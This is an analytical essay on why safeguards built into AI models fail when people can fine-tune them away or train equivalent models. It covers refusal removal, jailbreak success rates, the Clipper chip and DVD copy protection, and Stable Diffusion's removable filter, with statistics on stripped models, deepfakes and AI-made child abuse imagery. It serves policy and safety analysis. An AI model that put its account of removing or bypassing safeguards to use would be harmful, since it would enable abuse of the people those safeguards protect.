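# Why a safeguard built into the program is not enough if someone can build a version without it

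## What the argument says and what it assumes

Many computer programs restrict what people can do with them. DVD-playing software will not copy a disc, and an AI chatbot will decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. A built-in safeguard is a restriction like these that exists only in the program. The argument is that such a safeguard cannot prevent misuse on its own, because someone will remove it from a copy or build an equivalent program without it.

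The argument came up in the 1990s over encryption and DVDs, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell now draws on a version of it to argue for chips that run only approved software. In 2026 it matters mostly for deciding whether a company should publish an AI model, who should get to use an unpublished one, and what a government can achieve by regulating either.

### Weights, refusals and filters

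An AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers. Developers call these numbers weights. Training sets them, and whoever holds the file can run the model and change it. With a closed model the weights stay with the developer, and everyone else sends requests to the developer's service. With an open-weight model anyone can download the file. (Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, since the developer usually keeps the training code and the data.)

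After its main training, a model will answer almost any request, so developers give it refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful ones. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Many developers also add an outside filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. A finished model can be fine-tuned, which means training it further on a small set of examples. People use fine-tuning for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also undo refusal training.

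A filter's value depends on whose computer it runs on. Users can't tamper with it when it runs on the developer's servers. But when the same filter is shipped with open weights, it runs on the user's own machine, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that switching it off there is trivial.

### Removal

In the removal form of the argument, someone downloads a copy of the program, takes out the safeguard and keeps the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives what is in effect the official statement of this argument. It says that malicious actors can fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful uses, delete the code meant to prevent such uses, or undo the earlier safety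 training, and that the developer cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. The report describes how the technology behaves and does not recommend a policy.

Removing a safeguard often takes little work. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse protective training. Researchers are trying to increase models' tamper resistance, which is the amount of work it takes to undo their safeguards. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can increase it without limit. In their view, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can at most make the work onerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the same concern and concludes that finding out the worst an open-weight model could do requires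 testing it after malicious fine-tuning as well as in its released form.

Removing a safeguard differs from tricking a model that still has one. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a request so that the model may answer what it would normally refuse. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals, and the developer of a closed model can watch for the trick and train against it. Removing the safeguard changes the model itself, so every later user of that copy can make such requests without disguising them.

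Most of the published figures on how well safeguards hold up concern jailbreaks. The highlights of the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) state that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they get ten attempts. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of the institute's tests, which found that every system could still be bypassed in some way but that safeguards were improving. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. That is real progress on intact safeguards, but it is very little evidence about how hard they are to remove, because a model can become much harder to fool without becoming any harder to fine-tune.

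The two kinds of attack overlap in places. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers alter a model in limited ways without seeing its weights.

### Rebuilding

In the rebuilding form of the argument, a second developer trains a model of similar ability without needing the original. That developer either leaves the safeguard out or includes it and publishes the weights, which lets other people remove it.

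The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that although the cost of training the best model keeps rising, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls steeply once somebody has reached it. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip. Dangerous abilities are fixed levels in this sense, because a model good enough to help a novice attack a power grid can still do so after much better models have come out.

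Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the authorities had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a related point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. AI has no such bottleneck, they say, and its core techniques are so well known that adversaries can match the leading models within months. Estimates of the capability gap, the time open-weight models take to match a closed model, are roughly consistent with this. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year, and in August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*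 put it at only several months.

Researchers can also test rebuilding on a smaller scale. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute released work on whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If the agents can, controlling access to the original tool provides less protection than it seems to.

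Removing a safeguard and rebuilding the model without it call for different answers. Keeping the weights secret prevents removal as long as nobody steals them (Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025). Tamper resistance also helps against removal, within limits. Neither stops a rival from training an equivalent model from scratch, so a company that secures its weights may still fail to keep the ability out of circulation. A government can try to prevent rebuilding by keeping the ingredients scarce, chiefly advanced chips, or it can use the time before the equivalent model arrives to prepare. Toner calls that time an "adaptation buffer" and suggests using it to improve defences for critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, among other things, but grants that it may be too short if AI advances very fast.

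### The five premises

The argument needs five premises to get from "someone can make an unrestricted version" to "the safeguard will not prevent misuse".

1. Someone is able to make the unrestricted version.
2. Someone wants to.
3. The unrestricted version stays about as capable as the original.
4. A few users of it can do serious harm.
5. No other barrier stops them.

If any one of them is false in a particular case, the argument fails in that case.

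Some people clearly have both the ability and the desire to remove safeguards from today's open-weight language models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) lists 3,471 original models whose safeguards were deliberately removed, published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. They came from at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom published just one. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches and an AI classifier, and they count repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, but they would have to be off by a factor of about a thousand to cast doubt on the premise.

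People may want to remove a safeguard without wanting to hurt anyone. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on models with safeguards removed, and judged 411 of them, a quarter, to be explicitly malicious; the rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The person who removes the safeguard may never meet the person who misuses the result. For example, a hobbyist who finds refusals annoying might post a modified model that a fraudster then downloads. The second premise therefore requires only that someone has a motive to remove the safeguard, whatever that motive is. Someone who uses the result must still have a bad motive, but Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), thinks that a large population will always include such people, a few of whom would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves.

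The premise about capability depends on what is lost along with the safeguard. Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, so that knowledge is still usable once the refusals are removed. With data filtering, the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that filtering prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. If someone instead rebuilds the model without the safeguard, the premise depends on whether the capability gap is small enough for the rebuilt version to matter.

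Whether a few users can do serious harm depends more on the type of harm than on the model. Bostrom argues that the more damage a single act does, the harder it can be to carry out and still endanger the world. Abusive messages do damage roughly in proportion to the number of people sending them, so a few extra senders add little. With an engineered pandemic, one user would be enough. The harm also has to go beyond what people could already do with existing models and other technologies. The risk a release adds is usually called marginal risk, and a model stripped of its safeguards adds little if it only repeats what is in the library. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate in practice, and that a series of small increases that each look acceptable can add up to a large one.

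The argument also assumes that other barriers won't stop someone who has a version without the safeguard. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, notes that designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but estimates that only about two people could end civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Everyone else lacks the material or the means of delivery. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make a similar point about biological attacks, which require materials, specialised equipment and unwritten know-how. They propose adding obstacles at those later stages, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A cyberattack has fewer such stages, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they are worried about schools, hospitals and power grids. The assumption is probably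 safest where the misuse happens entirely on a computer.

### The arithmetic of many hands

Suppose that n people could each make the unrestricted version, independently of one another, and that each does so with probability p. Any one of them fails to with probability 1 − p. All of them fail to with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one makes it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance (p = 0.001) of building a version without the safeguard, the chance that at least one person does so is about 0.5% with five people, 63% with a thousand, and over 99.99% with 10,000. The people in the larger groups are no more skilled or ill-intentioned than those in the group of five.

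Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to people who mean well. Each person can take some step alone and judges its value with some random error. In one example the step is clearly harmful, yet with just four people the chance that at least one takes it is above 50%. This setup fits the removal of safeguards fairly well, since someone who publishes a model without its safeguards may sincerely believe they are doing a public service.

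Removal usually means a large n and a small p. Rebuilding at the frontier means a small n and a large p, because few organisations can train a frontier model, but they have strong commercial reasons to. A small n gives little protection when p is large. If five organisations each had an even chance of producing and releasing an equivalent, the formula would give a 97% chance that at least one would do so.

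The argument's weak point is its assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently. A technical obstacle that defeats one attacker may well defeat the next thousand, because they all try similar things. In the extreme case, where everyone succeeds or fails together, the chance of at least one success is p, or 0.1% in the example, however many people try. Rival developers are not independent either, since they buy the same chips and watch each other's releases.

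People also share the models they strip. 10a Labs counted about 89 newly stripped models a month before an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterward. Other accounts repackaged each stripped model 2.4 times on average, and three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. Repackaging does not change the chance that someone first succeeds in removing the safeguard, but it does affect how many people have the stripped model a week later.

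The formula also assumes that everyone has the same p. Sotos points out that one actor who is certain to act guarantees the outcome, regardless of the others. Smaller differences also make at least one success more likely than equal chances with the same average would. Since its assumptions can make the result too high or too low, the formula is better as an illustration of the effect of large numbers than as an estimate for any real model.

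### Why "not sufficient" does not mean "useless"

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* compared building an AI model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply that May, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, granted that they had made important points but rejected the blanket version of their claim. It argued that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that working out which takes skill.

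The arithmetic supports the reply for some harms but not others. Suppose that all 10,000 people in the example would misuse an unrestricted model, that p is still one in a thousand, and that nobody shares. On average, ten of them get one. If each does a similar, modest amount of harm, the safeguard has prevented 99.9% of the total. But if one user is enough to cause a catastrophe, the safeguard has barely reduced the chance of one. To get the chance of at least one success below 5%, the developer would have to cut p to about one in 200,000.

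A safeguard can also delay the first event. Sotos applies the same formula over years and finds that the median wait is roughly 0.7 divided by the product of the number of actors and the yearly chance for each. For 10,000 people with a yearly chance of one in a thousand, that is less than a month. If a safeguard cuts that chance to a tenth, the wait is about eight months. The value of those months depends on what people do with them, which is Toner's point about the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what AI can do.

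Developers of closed models assume that any one safeguard will sometimes fail, so they combine several in training, filters and monitoring after release, a practice known as defence in depth. This works best when the safeguards fail independently, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to deal with the next. Releasing the weights removes much of this protection, because the safeguards that ship with the model are then all on the user's own computer. One determined person can remove them in an afternoon, or download a copy of the model with them already removed. The safeguards that remain are outside the program, such as a company checking an order for synthetic DNA before filling it.

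## Two cases from before AI: the Clipper chip and DVD copy protection

The US government and the film studios both faced this argument in the 1990s. The government promoted Clipper, a telephone encryption chip with a built-in way for the police to listen. Critics replied with the rebuilding form of the argument, that criminals would use some other encryption. The studios' copy protection for DVDs is an example of the removal form, because within three years of the first discs a free program could remove it.

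### How Clipper worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Labs at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. So the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up a different encryption system, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the new boxes at over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the old ones.

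The new system was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. It relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which someone other than the users keeps a copy of the key that unlocks their messages. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains the steps:

1. The factory gives each chip its own permanent key. It splits a copy of that key in two and deposits the parts with two government agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury.
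2. For each call, the two telephones agree on a temporary key and encrypt the conversation with it.
3. The chip also sends a "law enforcement access field". This holds the chip's serial number and the temporary key, which the chip has encrypted with its permanent key.
4. Police who have a court order read the serial number, collect the two parts of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

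A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field that looked valid. The NSA also kept the cipher secret and sealed it inside tamper-resistant hardware, so that nobody could write software that worked with Clipper telephones but left the field out. But these precautions did not affect people who used a different cipher, and nobody outside the federal government had to use Clipper.

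### The objection and the official answer

According to Blaze, people almost immediately asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could decrypt. Officials had already considered this objection. Two months before the announcement, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department sent a briefing paper to the White House's National Security Council. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that opposed Clipper, obtained the paper in 1995. According to EPIC (1995), the three agencies concluded that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, and that this would require legislation. But in public, the administration said it had no intention of making key escrow compulsory.

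Officials had a better answer than the briefing paper suggests. According to the National Research Council, senior officials accepted that some criminals and terrorists would always find encryption without escrow. Their main target was the careless criminal, who uses whatever is in the shops and would get unbreakable encryption without trying if ordinary telephones came with it. If those telephones used Clipper instead, the police could still listen, and might even learn more than before, because people talk freely when they think a line is secure. Even a careful criminal would sometimes have to call outsiders who had no special equipment.

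This plan could work even if alternatives existed, as long as Clipper became the normal choice. Officials told the council that they hoped it would.

### Blaze's result

The NSA lent Blaze a prototype of a related device, a card that used the same escrow system to encrypt computer data. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) asked whether someone could use the cipher while denying the police the key.

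The weak point was the receiving chip's test for a valid field. That chip doesn't know the sender's permanent key, so it cannot tell whether the encrypted copy of the temporary key is genuine. It can only verify a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the field and other details of the session. The checksum was 16 bits long, which allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. A random string of the right length therefore had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze's card could test a string in about 38 milliseconds, so the average search took

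65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 42 minutes.

The receiving chip would accept the resulting field and decrypt the message as usual, but police who opened the field would find random numbers.

Blaze acknowledged that nobody would wait 42 minutes for a telephone call to connect. The delay might not matter for email or stored files, and 60 cards working together would cut it to under 45 seconds. NIST, the standards agency responsible for the scheme, replied that the design had met its basic objective, which was a fair point about telephones (NIST, 1994). A 32-bit checksum would have stopped the attack, because the same search on one card would have taken about five years. But Blaze noted that the field had no spare room and that enlarging it would probably mean re-engineering much of the system.

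Other parts of the paper matter more for the argument. Blaze found that two people who cooperated could avoid sending the field at all, without any search, and that this was much harder to prevent. Blaze also considered encrypting a message with another cipher before giving it to the chip, but pointed out that anyone who trusted the other cipher didn't need the chip. Blaze predicted that writing a modified version might take expertise, but that installing it would take little or none, and that people would share it on the internet like any other software.

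### Why Clipper failed

Only AT&T made a full product around the chip. By early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone units, according to the National Research Council, not all of which contained Clipper. The customers for the Clipper-only model were mostly government agencies.

Blaze thinks the scheme would probably have failed even with a sound checksum. The government would have had to guard a growing database of keys, an obvious target for spies. Clipper also required a special chip when software could do the same job for almost nothing. The government promoted escrow mainly through export law, which classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the government offered easier terms for products with escrow, but few foreign customers wanted a product whose keys the US government held.

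Historians disagree about which of these problems was decisive. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, argue that the decisive one was the technology industry's warning that escrow would limit its growth abroad. They base this partly on interviews with people involved in the dispute, who they acknowledge may be protecting their reputations. Only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to take part. They also describe the spread of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program by Philip Zimmermann. Export law forbade sending it abroad without a licence, but it quickly spread around the world. US Customs investigated, and in 1996 prosecutors dropped the matter without giving a reason. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules and given up on escrow.

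Clipper's failure is evidence that it is hard to make a restricted product the default when customers can buy or download an unrestricted one. It is poor evidence about how criminals behave, because Clipper failed before many of them needed to evade it.

### Counting the versions without it

There were hundreds of unrestricted versions. EPIC (1995) reported in December that an industry survey had found over 450 encryption products from 27 countries. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States.

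The most recent of these counts appeared when officials in the US and Britain were again discussing compulsory access to encrypted data. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) identified 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source, meaning that anyone could copy and change their code. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a popular encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other people continued it in at least three versions, which the survey traced to France, Germany and Tanzania.

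The 1999 and 2016 surveys were not presented as complete, so their totals are lower bounds, and the difference between them is a poor measure of growth. Schneier and colleagues judged the products' quality largely from marketing material, which is weak evidence of how good the encryption is. Many of the products are also poor substitutes for a Clipper telephone, since only 35 of the foreign ones encrypted voice calls. These limitations do little to help the case for a compulsory back door, because a criminal needs only one product that works.

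Schneier and colleagues accept that a back door would catch criminals too lazy or foolish to switch, but say the police would catch these people anyway because of their other mistakes. Their survey measured what was available, not what criminals used, so it can't settle the point that officials in the 1990s based their case on.

Blaze reports that American police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it didn't stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six. His explanation is that investigators can usually get the key or an unencrypted copy of the message from some computer. These figures predate the messaging apps that encrypt everything by default, and they leave out any wiretaps that police didn't request because they expected them to be useless. Still, encryption caused far less trouble in these wiretaps than law enforcement had predicted in 1993.

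### The lock on DVDs

Film studios did not want to sell perfect digital copies of their films without some protection, so the makers of the DVD format adopted the Content Scramble System, or CSS, which encrypted the film. Each licensed manufacturer received a secret player key. Every disc carried about 400 copies of its own key, each encrypted for a different player key. A player decrypted the copy meant for it and used the result to decrypt the film.

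To get a player key, a manufacturer had to sign a licence that required it to keep the key secret and to build players that would not copy discs. If a key leaked, the studios could leave it off future discs, and players that used it would not play new films.

The system was weak because every player contained the secret. A standalone player was at least a sealed box, but manufacturers also sold software players for personal computers, where the owner can inspect any program. The keys were also only 40 bits long, which people usually attribute to the same US export rules that the government was using to promote escrow.

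In September 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online reverse-engineered a software player and extracted what was needed to decrypt a disc. The next month he posted DeCSS, a small Windows program that saved an unlocked copy of a film. Within weeks the programmer Frank Stevenson published an analysis showing that CSS was weaker than even its short keys implied. An attacker with no player key could recover a disc's key in roughly 33 million steps, instead of the trillion or so that a 40-bit key should require, so cancelling the leaked player key was pointless.

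### The law behind the lock

Congress had expected people to break such locks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which carried out a 1996 treaty, includes what is called an anti-circumvention law. It prohibits breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. Most of the law's effect came from the ban on tools, since a studio can't watch what millions of people do at home but can find a company that sells a copying program or a website that offers one.

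Eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted DeCSS on its website. In August 2000, in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to stop distributing the program and linking to sites that offered it. The defence had argued that the act covers only a lock that "effectively controls access", and that a lock a teenager could break was not effective. Kaplan rejected this reading, which would have left any lock that could be broken without legal protection. Under the statute, even a weak lock is effective if, in normal operation, opening it takes a key or process that the copyright owner has authorised.

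Kaplan was more troubled by the argument that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. He compared ordinary infringement to an outbreak from a poisoned well, which ends when someone closes the well, and DeCSS to a contagious disease, since everyone who received it could pass it on. He took this as a reason to act against distributors early. In November 2001 an appeals court upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. The court agreed that computer code is speech but held that the government may restrict what code does.

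In a separate California case, the body that licensed CSS sued people who had republished DeCSS, claiming that they were disclosing a trade secret. In 2004 a state appeals court threw out the preliminary order against one of them, Andrew Bunner, because the information had probably spread too widely to count as a secret by the time the licensing body asked for the order. Unlike trade secret law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act applies however many copies are in circulation.

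Norway had no anti-circumvention law at the time, so prosecutors charged Johansen under a section of the penal code on breaking into other people's data. The Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, reasoning that he had bought his discs legally and was entitled to the films on them whatever player he used. An appeals court acquitted him again that December, and the prosecutors gave up. These rulings don't contradict the American ones, because the Norwegian judges mainly decided whether a person could break into a disc he owned, while the American judges decided whether someone could distribute the tool. Norway passed an anti-circumvention law in 2005.

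### What the lock and the law achieved

Neither stopped DeCSS or its successors. VLC, a free French media player that became one of the most popular in the world, plays DVDs using unlicensed decryption code. Decrypted films also circulated widely on file-sharing networks. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), four Microsoft engineers, Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, explained that this happens because a few skilled people extract the film and everybody else copies the result. An ordinary downloader never has to break the copy protection or even know about it.

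The lock did have a large effect on companies. CDs had no comparable lock, and from 2001 Apple's iTunes could copy them to a computer with a click. Apple and Microsoft never offered the same feature for DVDs. When a firm called 321 Studios sold a DVD-copying program in ordinary shops, a federal judge stopped the sales in 2004, and the firm closed a few months later. In 2009 Marilyn Hall Patel, the judge who had held in 1996 that encryption code was speech, blocked RealDVD, a program that saved films to a computer but put a new lock on each copy.

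As a result, anyone who wanted to copy a rented disc had to find an unofficial program, trust it and learn to use it. That was not hard, but many people never did it. American DVD sales kept rising until the mid-2000s, years after DeCSS appeared. It is difficult to say how much CSS contributed to that growth, because films were also much larger than songs and slow to download at the time.

The law made things harder for people who were not pirates. Johansen said DeCSS was meant to help people watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. Since 2010 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions to the act, has let documentary makers and others break CSS to use short clips, but the exceptions don't allow anyone to supply them with the tool to do it.

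### How the five premises fared

In both cases, people could make an unrestricted version and wanted to. Most meant no harm. Zimmermann wanted privacy, foreign firms wanted customers, and Linux users wanted to watch films. The unrestricted version was also at least as good as the original. An unlocked film has the same picture and sound, and encryption software was cheaper than Clipper, although both people on a call had to use compatible products.

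The premise that no other barrier stands in the way fits these cases less well. The police could often get a suspect's messages without breaking the encryption. The law and slow connections kept many people from copying DVDs even though the copy protection had failed.

The cases differ most in whether a few users can do serious harm. Only one group had to break CSS for everyone to benefit, but studios still gained from each would-be copier whom the lock and the law deterred, because they lose money one viewer at a time. Clipper's escrow system would have been useful against everyday crime even if it caught only careless criminals. But Jarvis and Martin say that fear of terrorists using encryption was a primary reason Clinton did not relax the controls. A single competent group with a copy of PGP could have defeated escrow as a safeguard against terrorism.

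## Stable Diffusion: a filter shipped beside an open image model

By 2022 several AI models could turn a written description into a realistic picture, but companies such as OpenAI kept theirs closed, partly because they feared misuse. Stability AI then let anyone download a comparable model, Stable Diffusion. It announced a release for researchers on 10 August and opened the model to everyone 12 days later, according to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022). The model came with a filter meant to block sexual pictures. The developers had added it only three days before the public release.

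### How the filter worked

The filter was a separate program that checked finished pictures. It converted each picture into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared that list with 17 stored lists, each representing an unwanted concept. If the picture's list was too similar to any of the 17, the filter blacked out the picture. Rando and colleagues found that all 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity, so the filter did not check for violence. It also did not limit realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI's rival model did not allow at the time.

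The filter ran after the model had made the picture, and only decided whether the user would see it. The model itself had no refusal training. Because the code was open, people who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers could choose whether to run the filter. Many of them, such as artists who paint nudes, had innocent reasons not to.

The filter still applied to people who used Stable Diffusion through a company's website, if the company ran the filter on its own servers. Others kept it because it came with the program and they had no reason to change it, much as American officials had hoped Clipper would become the default. But the people who most want the blocked pictures are the least likely to keep the filter.

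### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The most serious misuse is the creation of sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), offenders train ordinary models further on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to one another. One anonymous web page linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

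The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, discovered that page. It also publishes the figures that journalists and ministers usually quote. For 2025 it gave three very different growth rates, in *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026):

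| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI videos alone | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |

(The 2024 figure in the middle row follows from the 14% rise.)

The rates differ because they are based on different units. One report can contain a single picture or hundreds, and the enormous rise in videos starts from only 13. If the IWF used the same definitions throughout, subtracting the videos from the totals suggests that still images fell by about a third in 2025.

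*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). Because stills fell in 2025, the 40% rise exaggerates the longer trend. The half-year figure is about 10% below the total for all of 2024, which still means a much faster pace than in that year.

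These numbers cover only what analysts found, and nobody knows how much material stays on private computers. To decide whether an image is AI-made, analysts look for obvious mistakes and consider what victims say, among other things, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). They therefore probably miss more AI-made images as the models improve. One person can make a large set of images of the same child, as the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out, so a rise in images need not mean a similar rise in offenders or victims. The totals also do not separate images by the program that made them, so they cannot show how many a working filter would have prevented.

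Children's own reports avoid some of these problems. Report Remove is a British service that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing. The figure also leaves out children who don't know about the service or are too ashamed to use it.

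### Models of particular people

Removing the filter gives someone a model that will draw nudity. To depict a particular person, they usually also need to teach the model what that person looks like. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 models modified to depict particular people on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. Most were on Civitai, and 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

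Making one of these models takes a small set of photographs and a good home computer, and using one takes less. The models averaged more than 400 downloads each, so most users relied on somebody else's work, as most people who copied DVDs did.

Hawkins counted the models using their metadata, which consists of the uploaders' names, tags and descriptions for them. This method works for tens of thousands of files, but it can miss models with uninformative labels and cannot show how people used the ones it finds. Many labels signalled an intent to make sexual images, but some users probably wanted harmless ones, such as a film star in a spacesuit. One person may also download a model several times. The 15 million downloads therefore measure interest in the models, not the number of abusive pictures or abusers.

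### Nudification tools

A nudification tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). The article also reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than the nine. A French account of the study, *73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel*, adds that 73% of requests were sexual.

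The test of nine tools is good evidence that an ordinary visitor could get a fake nude without any skill, but it does not show how many visitors did. The 73% suggests that demand was high, though that figure depends heavily on which tools the researchers chose to observe.

These tools are a poor example of the argument about removing safeguards. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, identifies them as Spaces, small applications that people use through Hugging Face's website. Whoever set up the tools had not included an effective filter, so visitors had no safeguard to remove. The tools' creators or Hugging Face could add one on the server. Some visitors would then run a model at home, but many would not bother. AI Forensics asked Hugging Face for stronger moderation, and France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European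 Commission and two French authorities.

Closed models can cause the same harm when their owners allow it. In January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, on a large scale to make women in photographs appear undressed. The company later restricted the feature for everyone at once, which Stability AI could not do with copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

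Public figures are frequent targets. In October Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026) covered research that linked 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, to nudification platforms. The figure is better evidence of who is targeted than of how many fake images exist.

### Cleaning the training data

Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably work much better than any filter on the output. Stability AI soon tried this, removing most adult content from the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released that November. Users complained about the change and about badly drawn human figures, and two weeks later the company released version 2.1, for which it filtered the data less strictly.

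There was another reason to clean the data. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, the huge public list of web images that Stability AI had drawn its training data from, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The organisation behind the list withdrew it and, the following year, published a cleaned version.

Users can still teach a model what its developer left out, though the work required seems to depend on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude from studies of language models that leaving whole scientific fields out of the training data can create a lasting safeguard, but leaving out examples of simpler behaviour, such as toxic language, does not. Nudity is probably more like toxic language in this respect, because an image model that already draws people well has little left to learn. Cleaning the data for version 2 also did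 not change version 1, which people could keep using and modifying.

### Making the tools a crime

British law already prohibited making, possessing or sharing sexual images of children, including AI-made ones, but it did not prohibit the modified models that produce them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, makes it a crime to create, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A generator can be a program, a file or a service, so the law covers a set of weights on a laptop.

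The government says the offence is not aimed at developers of general-purpose models whose customers misuse them. A related part of the act allows ministers to let approved organisations hold such generators for testing. Without this permission, a developer would risk breaking the law by testing whether a model can make illegal images.

It is unclear whether the offence is in force yet. In late August the official text still marked it as not in force. News reports in October, including *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), described adapting or distributing such models as already illegal, perhaps because Parliament had passed the law. A Ministry of Justice circular in November, summarised by Powell in *MOJ circular*, announced the start of several other offences in the act but did not mention this one.

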